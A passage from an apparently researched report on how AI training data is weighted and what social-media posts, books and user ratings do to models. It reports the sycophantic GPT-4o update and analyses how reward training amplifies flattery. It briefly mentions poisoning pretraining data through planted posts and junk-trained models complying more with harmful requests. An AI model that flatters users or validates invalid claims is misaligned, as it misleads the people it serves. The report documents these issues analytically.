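| The company uses them seven times | 0.7 trillion | 4.7% |
| A model rewrites them at a quarter of the length | 0.05 trillion | 0.3% |

The same archive could supply anywhere from 0.3% to 6.7% of training, so the size of X's or Facebook's archive is a poor guide to its influence on Grok or Muse Spark.

The stage of training matters too. If the company put 5 billion tokens of posts into a midtraining stage of 100 billion, the posts would make up 5% of that stage but be equal to only 0.03% of the 15-trillion-token run. An overall percentage could make them look negligible even if they strongly affected how the model writes.

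### How developers choose the weights

Training a full-size model on every possible mix would be too expensive. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes how developers usually experiment instead on proxy models, which are similar in design to the final model but far smaller.

The simplest experiment is an ablation. For midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues trained a partly finished model on a mixture of the new source and web text, then compared it with one trained on web text alone. They tested 25 sources of mathematics in 80 such runs and kept five of them. Sources that did well on their own then went into full-length trials with the other candidates, because their benefits might overlap.

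Ablations become impractical when there are dozens of sources and each could have any weight, so developers use regression, which estimates a formula from a limited number of trials. A widely cited method, RegMix, draws hundreds of random mixes, trains a tiny model on each, and fits a formula that predicts performance from the weights. A computer can then use the formula to evaluate thousands of untried mixes in moments. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) reports that RegMix's main experiment used 512 models with 1 million parameters each (not counting those that represent the vocabulary), trained on 1 billion tokens from 17 sources.

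For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained proxy models of 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each. They used about five models for every source or topic, or about 120 models for 24 topics. Because training computation grows roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens, all 120 together need less than a ten-thousandth of the computation for the 32-billion-parameter model.

They fitted a separate formula for each test, predicting how well a model would do from the weights it trained on. The measure was bits per byte, a form of loss in which lower is better. They then searched for the weights with the best predicted average, subject to a limit on repetition:

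wᵢ ≤ R × nᵢ / D

Here R is the most times the developer will use a source, and D is the length of the training run in tokens. With R at 7 and D at 5.93 trillion, Wikipedia and Wikibooks could make up at most 0.4% of Dolma 3, however useful they were. A small forum with excellent posts would be limited in the same way.

The sources kept changing during this work. To avoid starting again each time, Ettinger and colleagues froze the mix they had already found, treated it as one source, and searched for the best way to combine it with the new material. This let them add the PDFs late, but the final weights partly reflect the order in which the datasets were ready. They also chose the web topics using an older web dataset, expecting the preferences to carry over.

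The chosen web mix gave much more weight to science, mathematics and software. In models of 1 billion parameters, it improved bits per byte by 0.056 on average compared with the natural proportions of the web. Scores got worse on 13 of the 54 tests, though none by more than 0.035.

The resulting mix depends heavily on which tests the developer uses, so it reflects that choice as much as the value of the text. When Ettinger and colleagues changed the tests to emphasise mathematics, coding or general questions, the method produced a different mix for each, favouring that ability. A company that tested how well its model understood slang or current arguments would probably give social-media posts more weight than one that tested only code and mathematics.

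Other methods adjust the weights of the sources during training. DoReMi updates them over several rounds on a small model, then uses their average to train the large one. RegMix-D also changes the weights while the large model trains. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method beat RegMix across 13 tests with a quarter as many proxy models, though it was tested on a model of only 1 billion parameters. If frontier developers vary the weights in this way, a single percentage for each source would not show when the model saw it.

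### When small trials mislead

All these methods assume that the best mix for a small model is also the best for a large one. RegMix needs only the ranking of mixes to stay the same, so that a mix which beats another at 1 million parameters also beats it at 1 billion, even if the small models are much worse than the large one. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* points out that this is why RegMix's developers judged it mainly by how well it predicted rankings.

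Rankings can change for several reasons. If a tiny model cannot do a task at all, its scores don't show which data would help. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that very small trials are inaccurate for mathematics and code because the models have not trained enough. Many large teams use medium-sized models instead, which many research institutes cannot afford.

Another problem is that small trials repeat data less often than the full run does, the mismatch that *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) is named after. For example, Dolma 3 has 34.1 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. At a weight of 2.6%, a trial of 3 billion tokens uses about 77 million of them and repeats none, but the full run goes through the whole collection about four and a half times. The trial therefore measures the value of new text, while most of the text the large model gets from this source is repeated.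 Small sources are the most likely to look better in trials than they turn out to be in the full run. A developer can reduce the error by shrinking the source along with the trial, so that the small model repeats it as often as the large one will.

### What the books added to Llama

Even a well-designed ablation may miss the effect of a small source, because two models trained on the same data will get different scores if the documents are in a different order or the weights start from different random values. In the dispute over Meta's use of books, for example, the evidence appears to show that the books helped as a group but that each book alone made no difference.

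Meta downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to find out whether its books were worth training on. It replaced part of Llama's training data with LibGen books and retrained the model. According to the technology news site dev.ua, adding science, technology and fiction books raised the score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, by 4.5%, while adding fiction alone raised it by 6%. An internal document reported a gain of 5.5% on SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations.

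An expert witness for Meta said that a single book changed the model's performance on standard tests by less than 0.06%, "a meaningless change no different from noise", according to a report quoted in *This Is How Meta AI Staffers Deemed More Than 7 Million Books* (2025). Meta used this to argue that none of the plaintiffs' works had economic value on its own as training data.

Some arithmetic shows why a single book is so hard to measure. Let σ be the typical variation in score between training runs on the same data, and δ the true effect of a source. If a developer trains n models with the source and n without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For the effect to be twice that error, a common minimum for taking a result seriously, the developer needs:

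n ≥ 8σ² / δ²

If scores vary by half a point between runs, one model of each kind is enough to detect a gain of 5 points. Detecting a gain of 0.06 points would take about 556 models of each kind, or more than 1,100 training runs, which would be too expensive with a large model.

The 0.06% figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on what the expert could detect, not an estimate of a book's average contribution. If 7 million books together added 5 points and each contributed equally, one book would add less than a millionth of a point, which would be impossible to detect even though the whole collection had a clear effect. The plaintiffs made a similar point about money, arguing that the low value of a single book is irrelevant when publishers can license thousands at once. Chhabria also thought developers would be interested in licensing books in bulk.

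The gains from the whole collection are also less certain than they look. BoolQ has 15,942 questions, so chance differences in which questions it includes would typically shift a score by less than half a point. But Ettinger and colleagues dropped BoolQ from their tests because models tended to swing between favouring "yes" and favouring "no". If 60% of the correct answers were "yes", a model that switched from always answering "yes" to always "no" would fall from 60% to 40% without losing any knowledge. If such swings gave scores a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, a 5-point gain from one pair of runs would be only 1.2 times its standard error. Meta would then have needed three runs of each kind to be reasonably confident in the gain.

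Fiction alone also did better than fiction with science and technology, which is odd. The extra books may have displaced something more useful, but a gap of 1.5 points on such an unstable test could easily be chance. SocialIQA offers only limited support because it was also hard to predict in the earlier comparison of 25 corpora.

Other evidence makes it likely that the books did help. Chhabria found plenty of evidence in the record that books improve a model's creativity and its ability to write long texts. Meta's staff were eager to get more of them, and one expert said they were valuable because they were "long but consistent". A test of yes-or-no questions would hardly measure those benefits. Each side also had reasons both to stress and to play down the value of books. Meta needed to show that books in general were useful but that the plaintiffs' books were worth nothing. The plaintiffs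 wanted their books to be valuable enough to license but unnecessary for building a model, so they argued in their brief that piracy made Meta's models only "marginally better" than some competitors.

A test aimed at a particular source can detect effects that general tests miss. *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) used fill-in-the-blank questions to test GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini on books inside and outside Books3. A critique, *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects that such questions measure how much of a book a model has memorised, which is not what most people mean by performance. That is a fair objection to using the results to set a price for books, but memorisation is more relevant to investigating where a model's answers about a book came from. The effect of being in Books3 was also stronger for less popular titles, probably because the models had fewer reviews and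 summaries of them to learn from. Posts on an obscure subject that people discuss on only one platform may likewise have effects that a general test would not show.

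## What social-media posts do to knowledge, style and reasoning

Companies that own social networks say that posts give a model things other text lacks: recent events, slang, dialect, humour, local knowledge and back-and-forth conversation. These claims are plausible, but the companies have not published ablations to support them. Meta, for example, says that public posts make its models aware of context but gives no test results, and it attributes the models' "general intelligence" to public web pages and licensed data.

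### Testing the owners' claims

The claim about recent events has the best support, though that support is indirect. When Öncel and colleagues continued training models on newer web pages, most of the models answered more questions about later events correctly. Those pages were educational, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of posts. Newspapers also cover most large events, and a model can retrieve recent posts without training on them. Posts would add most on events that only social-media users wrote about, but nobody seems to have measured this.

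The flashcards made for Olmo 3 showed that Reddit is a useful source of facts, but they do not show what slang or conversation adds.

*Enhancing Rumor Detection Methods with Propagation Structure Infused Language Model* (2025) offers some evidence about the value of conversations as training data. It describes SoLM, a small specialised model trained on Twitter posts to help a program detect rumours there. Removing only the ordinary pre-training on tweets lowered the score from 86.6 to 85.8 on one set of rumours and from 89.2 to 88.1 on another. Removing only a second stage, in which SoLM learned how the posts in a thread relate to one another, lowered the scores by 1.6 and 1.9 points. For this task, learning the pattern of replies helped more than learning the wording of the posts. That favours the owner of a network, which has the complete threads, over a scraper that may have collected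 only some of the posts. The gains were small, though, and they concern understanding Twitter, a much narrower skill than answering questions well.

In Laubrock's German experiment, correct examples from news texts made a model worse at judging chat messages. This also suggests that models may need informal text to handle informal text, though it does not show that the text has to come from a social network.

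The only evidence that social-media posts teach models dialect, humour and local knowledge is the word of the platforms' owners. Meta could test the claim by training two small models, one with Facebook posts and one with the same amount of other informal text, then asking both about regional words, jokes and local bus services. Without the second model, a good result might only show that informal text of any kind helps.

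### The "brain rot" experiment

The most direct evidence that posts can do harm comes from *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025; revised October 2026). The team further trained four finished assistants (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B) on real Twitter posts from 2021 to 2023.

Xing and colleagues defined junk posts in two ways. The first definition used length and engagement. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes combined, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. The second definition used content. Junk posts contained conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims, clickbait or showing off, while control posts were factual or well reasoned. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts by content, and its labels matched those of three human annotators 76% of the time.

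Each set contained 1.22 million tokens, with junk making up 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the total. Xing and colleagues trained each model on its posts three times, then fine-tuned every model on the same 5,000 instructions and answers. Because the amount of text and the procedure were the same, differences between the junk and control models should come from the posts.

These are the results for Llama 3 8B with junk defined by engagement, along with two comparisons. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions, which the model was told to think through step by step. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text. AdvBench measures compliance with harmful instructions, so a higher score is worse.

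| Text used for further training | ARC-Challenge | RULER, all tasks | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Control posts only | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| Junk only | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |

On RULER-CWE, the part of RULER that asks for the most common words in a passage, the score fell from 83.7 after training on control posts to 52.3 after training on junk posts. Scores on the simplest searches for a single fact barely dropped.

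A mix with 20% junk did almost no more harm than the control posts. Junk defined by content did even less harm. On its own, it reduced the ARC-Challenge score from 76.6 to 67.7, but when control posts made up a fifth of the mix, the score was 77.6. Mixing in better text prevented much of the damage, and developers normally mix their sources.

The published headline figures also come from Llama, the most sensitive of the four models. On ARC-Challenge, the gap between the control and junk conditions was 14.9 points for Llama, 6.7 for the smaller Qwen2.5, 4.5 for the larger Qwen2.5 and 3.9 for Qwen3. The average gap is 7.5 points, about half of Llama's.

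In the last two rows of the table, random posts did no more harm on ARC-Challenge than ordinary web pages, and both lowered Llama's score by about 10 points. Half of its 20-point fall after junk might therefore have happened with almost any new text. On RULER, random posts lowered the score far more than web pages did. Posts are short, so a model trained only on them gets little practice with long passages. Short, popular posts lowered scores more than either comparison on all three tests, which is the best evidence that something about these posts does harm beyond the disruption of further training.

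### Skipped steps and dark traits

After training on junk, Llama usually skipped the reasoning when it got a science question wrong. GPT-4o mini classified 84% of these mistakes as having no reasoning at all, and a separate count in the paper's appendix gives 75%. Missing reasoning was also the most common fault before the junk training, so the junk made an existing weakness worse. A model trained on thousands of very short texts may have learned to answer briefly.

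The brevity of the posts explains only part of the effect on Llama's reasoning. Llama got 402 questions wrong after training on posts chosen only for being short, and 501 wrong after training on posts that were both short and popular. It gave no reasoning in 30% of its wrong answers in the first case and 75% in the second.

On reasoning, choosing posts by popularity alone produced a gap of 16.6 points between junk and control, compared with 10 points for length alone. Length produced a larger gap than popularity on RULER (16.9 points against 13.7) and a much larger one on AdvBench (28.6 against 6.4). Xing and colleagues describe popularity as a better indicator of the effect than length, but these results support that only for reasoning.

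The training data did not include the number of likes, so the effect of popularity must come from the text itself. The short, popular posts were angrier and more negative than the control posts and referred to their writers more often. They were not more repetitive, so duplication is unlikely to explain the effect.

The personality results attracted the most attention. Fortune (2025) reported that junk brought out the models' "darkest traits", including psychopathy and narcissism. The scores come from multiple-choice questions about how to act in particular situations. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 before training to 75.7 after junk and 39.7 after control posts. The control posts, which were long and which nobody liked, therefore produced an increase about half as large as junk did. The larger Qwen2.5 scored 1.1 after junk and 0.3 after control posts, too low to suggest a dark personality.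 All four models became less agreeable than their controls, but the difference was less than 3 points in every model except Llama.

Xing and colleagues' project page, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, has figures from the first version of the study. Llama's psychopathy score with 50% junk was 57.2 in that version and is 29.4 in the revised one. The control model's ARC-Challenge score also changed, from 74.9 to 72.1, while the scores for pure junk stayed the same. A personality score that changes this much between versions of an experiment is weak evidence about how a model will behave.

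### How much of the damage lasts

Xing and colleagues tried to repair the Llama model they had trained on junk. The best results came from fine-tuning it on 50,000 instructions instead of 5,000, which took 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. This reduced the gap to the original model from 22.9 points to 9 on RULER, but only from 20 points to 17.3 on ARC-Challenge. Further training on clean web pages helped less.

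Another test used criticism without retraining. After six rounds in which GPT-4o mini pointed out the faults in each answer, Llama skipped steps about as rarely as the original model. When Llama criticised its own answers, it made more mistakes than before. The recovery with GPT-4o mini's help is hard to interpret, because GPT-4o mini supplied some of the missing reasoning and facts.

These repairs were small compared with what a frontier developer does after pre-training. Xing and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning on graded problems, the stage most likely to restore step-by-step reasoning. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) still gives some reason to expect a lasting effect. It reports that adding reasoning-rich text to pre-training raised scores by 19% on average, and that fine-tuning could not fully make up for leaving it out. Posts could therefore weaken a model's reasoning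 just by displacing better text, even if they did no direct damage.

### From the experiment to a frontier model

The experiment resembles a careless update to a finished assistant more than the normal way of building one. Xing and colleagues fed posts in bulk to models that had already been through post-training, whereas developers usually filter posts, mix them with other sources and do the post-training afterwards. The results also depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls the size of the updates. Cutting it to one-tenth raised Llama's RULER score after training only on junk posts from 71 to 87.6, almost as large an improvement as replacing the junk with control posts.

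Larger models may be less affected, but the evidence is limited. Llama 3 70B lost 5 points on ARC-Challenge after training on junk. Xing and colleagues report no control run for that model, so some of the loss may come from further training of any kind. Google's PaLM, a leading model in 2022, drew half its training tokens from social-media conversations, so a model can train on a large share of posts and still have strong general ability.

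Fewer than 3% of the posts in the collection had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, so a random sample would contain few such posts. A company that treated popularity as a sign of quality and kept only the posts with the most engagement would come much closer to the harmful mix. Outsiders do not know whether xAI or Meta does this.

The revised version is also more cautious. Its title now calls the work a pilot study on Twitter/X. The project page describes data quality as "a causal driver of LLM capability decay", whereas the new abstract says only that social effects of data "could be a causal driver". Xing and colleagues warn against applying the results to Reddit, where discussions are longer and organised by topic. As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication.

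### Political leaning

Posts contain opinions as well as facts, so they might also affect a model's politics. Researchers usually measure a model's politics by asking whether it agrees with a list of statements. According to the research summarised in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026), assistants tend to lean left on social questions. But early tests exaggerated the lean, and small changes to a question's format can shift the result considerably.

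The most relevant experiment is now old. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the training of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of left-wing, centrist and right-wing text, three from Reddit and three from news sites. They first used a classifier to remove text that might be hateful, to avoid creating hateful models. They then scored each model on the political compass test, which uses 62 statements to measure social and economic views on separate scales from −10 to 10.

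Models generally moved towards the politics of the text they were trained on. The largest shift came from left-wing Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social views by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. News text had more effect on its economic views, moving them by 0.90 points, compared with 0.61 for Reddit. Feng and colleagues suggest that people on social media argue more about culture, while newspapers write more about the economy. Most of the shifts were small, and training for longer on more partisan text did not push the models to the extremes.

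Those shifts affected practical tasks. When Feng and colleagues turned the models into hate-speech detectors, the one trained on left-wing Reddit posts was better at spotting hatred of Black people (89.8 against 88.0), and the one trained on right-wing posts was better at spotting hatred of white people (86.9 against 85.1). Overall accuracy barely changed, so a company that checked only that figure could miss these differences.

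Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) later examined the corpora of open models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They used AI models to label samples of documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, leaving out code and mathematics.

| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3 pre-training) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
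| Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3 fine-tuning examples | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3 preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Political documents were a small minority throughout the data. They were rarest in the post-training data, but also most one-sided there. The labels probably understate the number of left-leaning documents, since the AI models more often misclassified those as neutral.

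Ceron and colleagues then compared the views in each dataset with those of the model trained on it, across eight policy issues such as migration and welfare. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even the Olmo 3 base model, which had no post-training, leaned the same way as its corpus. But the four pre-training and midtraining datasets also agreed with one another, with an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon 2's views would probably match Olmo 3's corpus almost as well as its own. The correlation therefore cannot show which corpus a closed model learned from, and Ceron and colleagues say it does not prove that the data caused the models' views.

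In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result for 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. They found a strong match between the models' views and their training data, but not between those views and public opinion in surveys. If that holds more widely, a model's political views reflect those of people who write online rather than what most people think.

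Bias about countries may come from post-training instead. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested seven open-weight models before and after post-training. They described disputes between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably, then repeated each question with the countries in the opposite order. Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral. Afterwards, Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1.

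Six of the seven models moved in the direction their developer's nationality would suggest, with American and French models turning against China. With only seven models, a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance one time in eight, though a test that considered the size of the shifts made chance a less likely explanation. Qwen 2.5 was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the base models may have had leanings that a forced choice between two letters did not reveal.

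That possibility would reconcile the two sets of findings. Pre-training may give a model many political positions, and post-training may then determine which the assistant expresses. This explanation also fits the evidence that post-training data is more one-sided. Anyone investigating a political lean in a closed model therefore has reason to look at post-training first. This evidence is not enough to attribute Grok's political answers to X posts.

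A corpus also contains political text other than partisan posts. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) introduces a collection of 118 million state-media articles, built partly to measure how much government-controlled news is in web training data. Russia's English-language outlets cover world affairs broadly, while Ukraine's concentrate on Ukraine. A model could therefore learn a government's view of events abroad from news sites or from social-media posts that share their articles.

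### How a small source can set the tone

A model trained on many kinds of text learns many styles, and the text in its input largely determines which one it continues. A simplified calculation shows how posts can set the tone of an answer even if they make up little of the corpus. Suppose the model's style depends on how likely it is that the input came from a post:

odds(post, given the input) = odds(post) × p(input | posts) / p(input | other text)

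If posts supplied 1.3% of the training tokens, the starting odds that a piece of text comes from a post are about 1 to 76. A plain question about kettles might be equally likely in a post or elsewhere, so it leaves the odds unchanged. A question full of slang and hashtags might be 200 times as likely in a post as elsewhere, which would raise the odds to about 2.6 to 1, a probability of 72%. The model will then probably continue in the style of a post.

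Post-training counteracts this by teaching the model a polite, orderly style and tying it to a conversation format that ordinary posts do not have. An assistant's usual tone is therefore better evidence about its post-training than about its corpus. Instructing the model in a system prompt to write like a social-media user can bring the older style back, as in the kettle example.

Fine-tuning can quickly make an assistant sound normal again, but its reasoning may take longer to recover. In Xing and colleagues' experiment, Llama scored 29.6 on RULER straight after training on junk, partly because it had become bad at following instructions. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples raised the score to 71.8. On ARC-Challenge without step-by-step reasoning, however, the gap between the junk and control models grew from 5.2 points to 7.1, because the control model benefited more from the fine-tuning.

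Post-training does not remove every trace of style. Quirks that Tülu 3 picked up in fine-tuning generally survived two later stages of training. But nobody has published a comparable study that follows the humour or rudeness of a particular social network through a frontier developer's whole training process, so claims that a model "sounds like Reddit" or "sounds like X" remain impressions.

### Posts written by AI

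Posts are valuable as training data largely because people wrote them. Many users now write posts with AI assistants, and Grok replies publicly to users on X, so an unfiltered archive of recent posts contains AI output. The platforms do not publish reliable figures for how much. The posts Xing and colleagues used date from 2021 to 2023, so their results provide little evidence about today's mixture of human and AI writing.

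Repeated training on AI-written text can cause model collapse, in which each generation of models gets worse and rare kinds of text disappear first. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues tested this in continual pre-training, with models learning from the output of earlier ones. Accuracy fell consistently when the share of AI-written text was high. Filtering that text reduced the effect but did not remove it.

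This is a particular problem for the owners' claims. Slang, dialect and local knowledge are rare in the corpus as a whole, so they are among the first things a model would be likely to lose. A network whose users all polish their posts with the same few assistants would have less of the variety its owner advertises.

AI-written text isn't harmful in itself, and developers train on it deliberately, as with Olmo 3's flashcards. But developers know where their own synthetic data came from and can check it, whereas AI-written posts come unlabelled. Laubrock found that models are also poor at recognising AI-written text when asked directly.

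Some social-media posts may be written to influence models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) show in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that people can feasibly plant text in web-based training data through public comment and discussion pages.

Platform owners are better able to filter out AI-written posts than scrapers are, because they can see how quickly an account posts and whether it uses automated tools. They could also train only on posts from before late 2022, when ChatGPT was released. That would exclude most AI-written posts, but it would also exclude posts about recent events, and knowledge of recent events is the best-supported benefit of training on posts.

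## User conversations, ratings and work records

AI companies also collect data through their own products that scrapers can't copy. People ask assistants questions, rate the answers, and let coding tools read and change their files. These records often show whether an answer satisfied the person who asked, which ordinary web posts rarely do. Developers can turn that reaction into a training reward, which can quickly change a model's manner.

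### From a chat to a reward

A company can store a user's chat with an assistant and turn it into an example for fine-tuning. It may remove personal details first. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers check some Gemini chats for poor, inaccurate or harmful answers and suggest better ones. For example, if an assistant recommended pickle juice for descaling a kettle, a reviewer could suggest citric acid instead, and the user's question with the corrected answer would be a fine-tuning example.

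A thumbs-down shows that the user disliked an answer but doesn't supply a better one, so developers use ratings to train a reward model, which can then score new answers that nobody has rated. When people choose between two answers, A and B, the usual formula is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the reward model's score. Training adjusts the scores until the formula matches people's choices as closely as possible.

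Coding tools can calculate a reward without asking anyone for a rating. Cursor's Tab model suggests the next change as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

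0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training teaches the model to suggest nothing when acceptance is less likely than that. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion. After this training, the Tab model, which handles over 400 million requests a day, made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate rose by 28%. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mainly learned to withhold suggestions they would have rejected.

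Cursor also does this with Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result. In a trial with users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

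### Defaults and opt-outs

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 policies and help pages from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The table below uses that review for Meta. For the other companies, it mainly uses their own pages, including OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and xAI's EU summary.

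| Company | Trains on consumer chats by default? | How to refuse | What the refusal does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Rated chats; some cybersecurity sessions; Codex environments, which have their own setting |
| Anthropic | Users choose at sign-up; the Stanford review counts this as yes | Turn off the model improvement setting | Rated chats; chats flagged for safety review |
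| Google | Yes | Turn off "Keep Activity" | Chats sent with feedback; anonymised data made from chats |
| Meta | Yes, as of May 2025 | No clear method in the policies reviewed | Not stated |
| xAI | Not stated in its EU summary | Privacy settings and opt-outs | Not stated |

Most of these opt-outs don't cover chats that the user rates. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if someone who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may train on the entire conversation. When a user gives Google feedback, it also collects their chats from the previous 24 hours, including uploaded files. Rated chats come only from people who choose to give ratings, and they may want different things from an assistant than other users do.

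Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic trained on chats only with users' explicit permission. It announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that users could choose whether to allow training, but existing users had to decide by 8 October to keep using Claude. The company keeps chats for five years if users allow training and 30 days if they don't. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, opting out later doesn't remove data from models already trained or from training that has begun.

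OpenAI and Anthropic exclude business accounts from training data by default. King and colleagues object that this gives paying organisations privacy that ordinary users have to ask for. The exclusion also means that the chat data used for training will underrepresent the work people do on company accounts.

### The GPT-4o update

The main documented case of user ratings making a model worse is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers call flattery and undeserved agreement "sycophancy".

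OpenAI had combined several changes intended to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone altering the main reward. Suppose it favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 0.2 points, while the thumbs reward favours the flattering answer by 0.6. If the thumbs reward has a weight of w and the main reward has the rest, flattery scores higher when:

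0.6w > 0.2(1 − w), or w > 0.25

Training still favours honesty when the thumbs reward has a weight of 20%, but it favours flattery at 30%, even though that reward is still the smaller part of the total.

The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. This trial therefore relied on much the same evidence as the new reward and was unlikely to reveal the reward's faults. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

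Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behavioural problems block a release even when trial results look good, and to give expert testers' impressions more weight.

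It is uncertain how much of the flattery came from the thumbs reward. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an ablation that removed only that reward. It also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this was widespread.

### Do raters prefer flattery?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tested the common explanation that people reward models for agreeing with them. They compared preferred and rejected answers in three public datasets, using an AI grader to score how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claims and whether those claims deserved endorsement.

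| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

The preference for agreement was modest and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruits raters in five countries to study diverse values. The choice of raters and the instructions they receive may therefore matter as much as the use of ratings.

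*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of HH-RLHF, which found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The overall gap could still be small if every other feature also predicts preferences weakly.

A weak preference can still have a large effect once a developer trains on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines the usual form of this training, which raises the reward but penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. For a model that gives only two kinds of answer, agreeable and critical, the ideal result is:

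new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(Δr/β)

Δr is the difference in reward between the two kinds of answer, and β is the strength of the penalty. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the comparisons in which the two differed, which implies a Δr of about 0.35. If a model agrees 10% of the time before training, training raises that to about 14% when β is 1 and to about 79% when β is 0.1. Real training has other rewards that may push the opposite way, but the example shows why a developer can't dismiss a small bias in its ratings.

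Flattery has other causes too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI judges that emphasised values the researchers thought likely to favour flattery, such as empathy and supportiveness. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than with judges told to play those values down. Placing a profile of the user before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models without further training. A flattering answer may therefore result more from what the assistant has stored about the user than from anyone's ratings.

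### Goblins and broken tool calls

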